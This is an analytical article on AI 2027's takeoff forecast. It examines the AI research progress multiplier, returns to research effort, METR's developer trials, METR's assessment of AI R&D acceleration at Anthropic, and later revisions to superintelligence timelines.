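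The distinction is reasonable but doesn't imply a value of 4. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that capability gains are harder to measure than efficiency gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two separately, but leaves out the possibility that a shortage of experiment compute stops the process. Even the efficiency data are poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that range from below 1 to above 1, and warns that the underlying measures of research inputs and outputs are very imperfect.

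The disagreement between an r of 4 and Davidson's estimate of 1.2 is also smaller than it looks, because the 4 applies only to the stretch leading up to the SAR. Between the SAR and the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), the multiplier rises tenfold while total effort grows from 15 to 34 years, which implies an r of about 2.8. In the last gap, the multiplier rises eightfold while total effort grows from 34 to 129 years, which implies an r of about 1.6, fairly close to Davidson's estimate.

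### Too much guesswork

Newman objects more broadly that the forecast is a chain of guesses. Most of them build on one another, so their errors can add up, whereas errors can partly cancel when several methods estimate the same number. A commenter made a similar criticism of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a related forecast by Davidson and Houlden. Half the inputs to one of its main estimates were guesses by five AI company employees, and the commenter worried that readers would mistake formal presentation for evidence.

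Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that they rely heavily on judgment, but argue that nobody can forecast takeoff without it because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from. Lifland told Newman that the forecasts were very flawed but better than any evidence or intuition he had used before. He also mentioned a larger, unpublished survey of researchers that gave similar results to the earlier ones, though it was done more quickly and its questions may have been more confusing.

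This is a good defense of making the forecast, but it doesn't make the numbers more reliable. The simulation treats each multiplier as exact, even though one of Kokotajlo and Lifland's methods gave a 90% interval of 8 to 139 for the SAR multiplier. If the later multipliers scale in proportion to the SAR's, the conversion formula gives a takeoff of about two years at the low end of that interval and about four months at the high end. The human-only times add far more uncertainty.

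Newman points out that complex projects usually take longer than planned, so the human-only times may also be too short. Kokotajlo called this a reasonable criticism to the extent that the forecasts resemble planning. Lifland gives it less weight because AI advances have repeatedly come sooner than he expected. Over three years, his median date for human-level AI had moved from around 2060 to around 2031.

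Kokotajlo and Lifland used the past decade of AI progress to estimate how long it would take to overcome the scientific obstacles between a superhuman coder (SC) and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). But companies kept adding researchers and chips throughout that decade, while the human-only time holds both fixed. The same obstacles would have taken longer to overcome without that growth.

### The diminishing-returns error

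AI 2027's separate forecast of when superhuman coders will arrive contained a mistake about the multiplier. Lifland told AXRP that the timelines model treated a multiplier of 2 as permanently doubling the original pace of software progress. But as research gets harder, progress with AI slows along with human progress.

Suppose people working alone would need 1 year to double software efficiency, 1.5 years to double it again and 2.25 years for a third doubling. With a constant multiplier of 2, the three doublings take 0.5, 0.75 and 1.125 years, or about 2.4 years in total. The timelines model would in effect have given each doubling half a year, or 1.5 years for all three. The error made progress look too fast, and the gap would widen with every further doubling.

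The takeoff model avoids this mistake by comparing "like to like", as Lifland puts it. In the example, the human-only time of 4.75 years already includes the slowdown, so dividing it by 2 gives the correct 2.4 years.

However, the result of the division is only as accurate as the human-only time. Between SC and SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland account for diminishing returns by intuition instead of a formula. If they had roughly today's pace of research in mind when they chose 4 years, their estimate contains a version of the same error.

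### How much the errors would matter

The conversion formula can show which objections would change the forecast most. With the published multipliers and median human-only times, the three gaps add up to 0.85 years. (The simulation's median is longer, at thirteen months, because of its long tail of slow outcomes.) The other rows are illustrations, not forecasts:

| Change | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
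| None | 0.85 years |
| Every multiplier halved | 1.7 years |
| Every multiplier and every human-only time halved | 0.85 years |
| Multiplier stops rising at 1,000 | 0.86 years |
| Multiplier stops rising at 250 | 1.1 years |
| Multiplier stops rising at 100 | 1.7 years |
| Multiplier stops rising at 25 | 5 years |
| Multiplier stays at 5 | 24 years |
| r is 1.2 after the SAR | 2.6 years |
| r is 0.8 after the SAR | 10 years |

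The rows for r use the published multipliers but change how much research it takes to reach them. At an r of 1.2, the last two human-only times rise from 19 and 95 years to about 87 and 476 years.

The highest multipliers attract the most disbelief, but they hardly affect the result. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that the multiplier must level off, and say a ceiling of 1,000 would barely change the scenario. In the formula, that ceiling adds about three days to takeoff, and the limit of 100 from Newman's original example would only double its length.

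A severe shortage of experiment compute would matter far more. With an elasticity of 0.7, the multiplier would never get much past 5, and takeoff would last decades instead of months. Very long human-only times would also slow takeoff. If the last gap took humans alone a million years, the top of Kokotajlo and Lifland's range, it would still take about 1,700 years with their published multipliers.

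The formula holds computing power fixed, which is a reasonable simplification for a one-year takeoff but not for a five-year one, so the longest of these takeoffs are unrealistic in that respect. If experiment compute kept tripling every year, a company would have about 240 times as much after five years.

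## How the multiplier compares with measured speedups, and what replaced the model

Nobody can run the comparison that defines the multiplier, because it would require a leading AI company that does its research without AI. Researchers can measure narrower speedups, such as coding uplift, which is how much faster people code with AI, and labor uplift, which is how much faster they do all their research work with it. Both leave out the time experiments take to run, so both are normally larger than the multiplier.

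Suppose coding takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it twice as fast. The same work then takes three-quarters as long, which is a labor uplift of 1.33. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, as Cotra (2026) assumes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress rises with the square root of labor, and the multiplier is 1.15. Overall AI progress, about half of which comes from growth in computing power, would be about 8% faster. Researchers would probably gain somewhat more by switching to projects that need a lot of code, but the multiplier would still be far below 2.

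### Trials and surveys

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers working on codebases they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers overestimated how much AI was helping them, which is a reason to be careful with surveys on the subject.

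METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, or speedups of about 1.2 and 1.04. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown. The true effect was probably larger, because the experiment missed much of the work where AI helps most. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided.

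Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. Their estimates of coding uplift rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026, according to AI Futures Project. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the 1.25 is a median among some of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool and the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size, its wording and the coarseness of its questions.

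Output data don't rely on self-reports, but they have other problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies a labor uplift of more than 2 under standard economic models, if a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagreed. In August, AI Futures Project cited Greenblatt's private estimate of a labor uplift of 1.7, which would be a multiplier of about 1.3 under the square-root rule.

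### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from a METR team that spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. The team looked at how fast the company's models were improving, so it did not have to guess how coding speed affects research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can check only part of the case.

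The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analyzed the data in different ways, and 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

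Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude that AI has made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is what 80% of the extra 0.9 comes to. This is still not the multiplier, because overall progress includes the contribution of training compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, so algorithmic progress has to account for the gain. If it normally supplies half of overall progress, it must be running at 2.4 times its old pace to bring the average to 1.7. The same conversion turns METR's other estimates into multipliers:

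| Version of METR's estimate | Overall acceleration | Acceleration due to AI | Implied progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

If algorithms normally account for two-thirds of progress, the 2.4 falls to about 2.1. But diminishing returns should make the multiplier somewhat higher than the table shows, because after a year of fast progress, researchers without AI would struggle to match their old pace.

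The labor uplift behind these numbers would have to be very large. Cotra reasons that doubling overall progress takes a two- to threefold speedup in algorithmic progress, and therefore four to nine times as much labor. Cotra arrives at roughly 10 after allowing for ideas having become harder to find, which is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report. Both numbers are uncertain, and both are far above the 1.7 that Greenblatt had estimated only months earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of just 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Either labor uplift grew extremely quickly during 2026 or something besides AI labor explains more of the acceleration than METR thinks.

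In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) considers experiment compute a likely driver, and ruling out training compute doesn't rule it out. A company that runs many more experiments can improve its algorithms faster even if its researchers are no more productive. If Anthropic's experiment compute grew faster than before, part of the 2.4 is due to that faster growth.

Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The agreement between Anthropic and METR is only modest support, since METR's assessment relies on Anthropic's data.

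METR's estimate also applies to well-specified tasks, and AI is weaker where success is harder to check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kokotajlo and Lifland's higher multipliers depend on AI becoming very good at designing experiments, which takes some of the same judgment as designing evaluations.

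### Comparison with the scenario

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 1.9 at the end of the year. METR's main estimate therefore puts Anthropic ahead of the story, but the estimate that includes other developers' models puts Anthropic behind. Lifland and colleagues calculate a lead of five months. The simple conversion in the table gives only two or three months, because the story's multiplier rises from 1.9 at the end of 2026 to 4 in March 2027 and would pass 2.4 around late January.

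Until November, AI 2027's authors thought the world was running behind their scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by AI Futures Project in February 2026, put progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, AI Futures Project had raised this estimate to 70–90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them.

The multiplier scored among the worst in both gradings, mainly because the authors now think AI sped up research less in early 2025 than they believed when they wrote the scenario. By their revised estimates, the multiplier at the end of 2025 was only about as high as the scenario had put it at the beginning of the year.

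A low grade could therefore reflect a bad starting estimate, slow growth or both. Suppose a forecast has the multiplier rising from 1.2 to 1.4 in a year, but it actually rises from 1 to 1.2. The increase is as large as predicted, but the grade is zero because the multiplier has only reached the forecast's starting point.

Other measures still look much worse for the scenario than METR's estimate does. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the scenario with data on AI's performance in real work inside OpenAI and Google. The tasks AI can complete 80% of the time are more than 100 times as long in the scenario as at either company. AI may speed up research a great deal by doing many short tasks, in which case task length is a poor guide to the multiplier. But the scenario's path to a superhuman coder also requires AI to handle long projects alone, and on that measure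 the scenario looks far too fast.

### The multiplier as an output

The authors had already stopped using fixed multipliers when they graded the scenario. Their AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, calculates the multiplier. Human coders and AI agents supply coding labor, which combines with experiment compute to determine how much experimentation a company can do. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment. The resulting research effort improves algorithms, but the gains shrink as ideas get harder to find. Better algorithms and additional training compute produce more capable AI, which adds coding labor and improves research taste.

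A user who thinks experiments will be the main constraint can change that assumption and see how the multiplier changes. The model also lets computing power grow, unlike the takeoff forecast.

Its first milestone is the automated coder (AC), a somewhat weaker system than the superhuman coder (SC). A company with an AC would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

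The AI Futures Model gives much lower multipliers before this point than AI 2027's timelines model did. The older model was based on the assumption that an AI halfway to SC, counting in factors of ten of computing power and algorithmic efficiency combined, would also be halfway to SC's multiplier on a logarithmic scale. If the multiplier rises from 1 to 5, the halfway value is about 2.2. About half of the difference between the models comes from a bug in how the older one filled in the intermediate steps. With Lifland's median settings, the lower values and the correction for diminishing returns together delayed the predicted arrival of SC by about two years.

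After AI automates all of the research, extra coding labor adds little because compute for experiments is scarce. Whether takeoff sustains itself then depends mainly on research taste. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of the multiplier takes less time than the last, even without more compute.

With median settings, each doubling in the old model took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling take 1.2 times as long as the last. Raising the multiplier from 25 to 1,600 takes six doublings, which together take about three times as long as the first at a ratio of 0.7 and about ten times as long at 1.2.

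These ratios imply values of r, the measure of returns to research effort. When AI does all the research, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. A ratio of 0.7 corresponds to an r of about 2, and a ratio of 1.2 to an r of about 0.8. In the median case, the authors' r therefore fell from above Davidson's estimate of r, 1.2, to below it.

Most of the change comes from the estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The old forecast inferred this rate indirectly from the time humans alone would need to get from SC to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The new model bases it on how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability on various other measures. This gives the estimate some basis in data, although research taste may not improve at the same speed as other skills.

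The new model doesn't rule out the old forecast. In 38% of its simulations, improvements in taste alone still make each doubling faster than the last, and in 17% the doublings speed up at least as sharply as in the old model. Growing computing power and further coding automation also speed up progress. The model gives a 38% chance (coincidentally the same figure) that takeoff from SC to superintelligence is at least as fast as the old median. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's own median for takeoff was still about one year, and Lifland's was about two.

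### Revisions in 2026

The authors' forecasts for coding automation moved earlier as AI improved. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for AC had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They had found that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling faster than they had assumed, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo.

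The takeoff model in the August revision includes the time it takes to train a new AI before a company can benefit from better algorithms. The original forecast had treated this delay as negligible, and including it makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised one parameter, how quickly research taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3, while Kokotajlo left his at 3. Lifland made the change because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research, whose preliminary results suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers.

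AI Futures Project also added coding uplift to predict when AC will arrive. The model had previously relied on the length of tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knows what length would amount to full coding automation. The uplift needed for AC is easier to estimate, although today's uplift is harder to measure than today's task length.

The simplest version of this method assumes that uplift minus 1, the part of coding speed that AI adds, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months for the added part, and an uplift of 20 at AC. The added part therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months, so AC would arrive around May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time gives:

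| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months from August 2026 | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is 4 now, as Anthropic's staff reported in April | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is 1.2 now, as in METR's trial | 33 | May 2029 |
| Added part doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32, the full model's median | 25 | September 2028 |

The doubling time rests on the Anthropic surveys. The rise from 1.25 to 4 means that the part above 1 grew twelvefold in seven months, doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model behind the later survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually far ahead of the trend. Kokotajlo went up to 5 months in deference to Lifland's and Greenblatt's intuitions. If employees always exaggerate the part above 1 by the same factor, the doubling time isn't affected. But if they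 became more enthusiastic between the surveys, or if the two groups of respondents differed, some of the apparent growth could be spurious.

Kokotajlo found it encouraging that extrapolations of task length, coding uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates for AC. The extrapolations use different kinds of evidence, but the same person chose the uncertain parameters for all of them.

METR's investigation made these forecasts out of date within three months. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the team's, the chance in the August model that AI would be making overall progress 1.7 times as fast in November was less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

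Keeping only the simulations that matched a speedup of 1.7 gave a median SAR date of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date deserves less weight because it comes from a small minority of fast-moving simulations in a model that had just made a large error. The authors looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

An earlier SAR doesn't necessarily mean a faster takeoff afterward. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly toward early automation of AI research but only moderately toward an accelerating takeoff. Davidson thinks a doubling of progress from extra labor rules out the most severe shortages of experiment compute, but not shortages that appear later. The formula for combining labor and compute leads to the same conclusion. An elasticity of substitution of 0.5 would limit the speedup to 2, which is hard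 to reconcile with a multiplier of 2.4. Erdil and Barnett's 0.7 would allow a speedup of about 5, which is compatible with everything METR measured.

Tadepalli adds that progress toward automated AI research is weak evidence about the step from a SAR to AI that surpasses experts in every field. That step may require data from outside AI research, and better researchers wouldn't necessarily help a company collect it faster.
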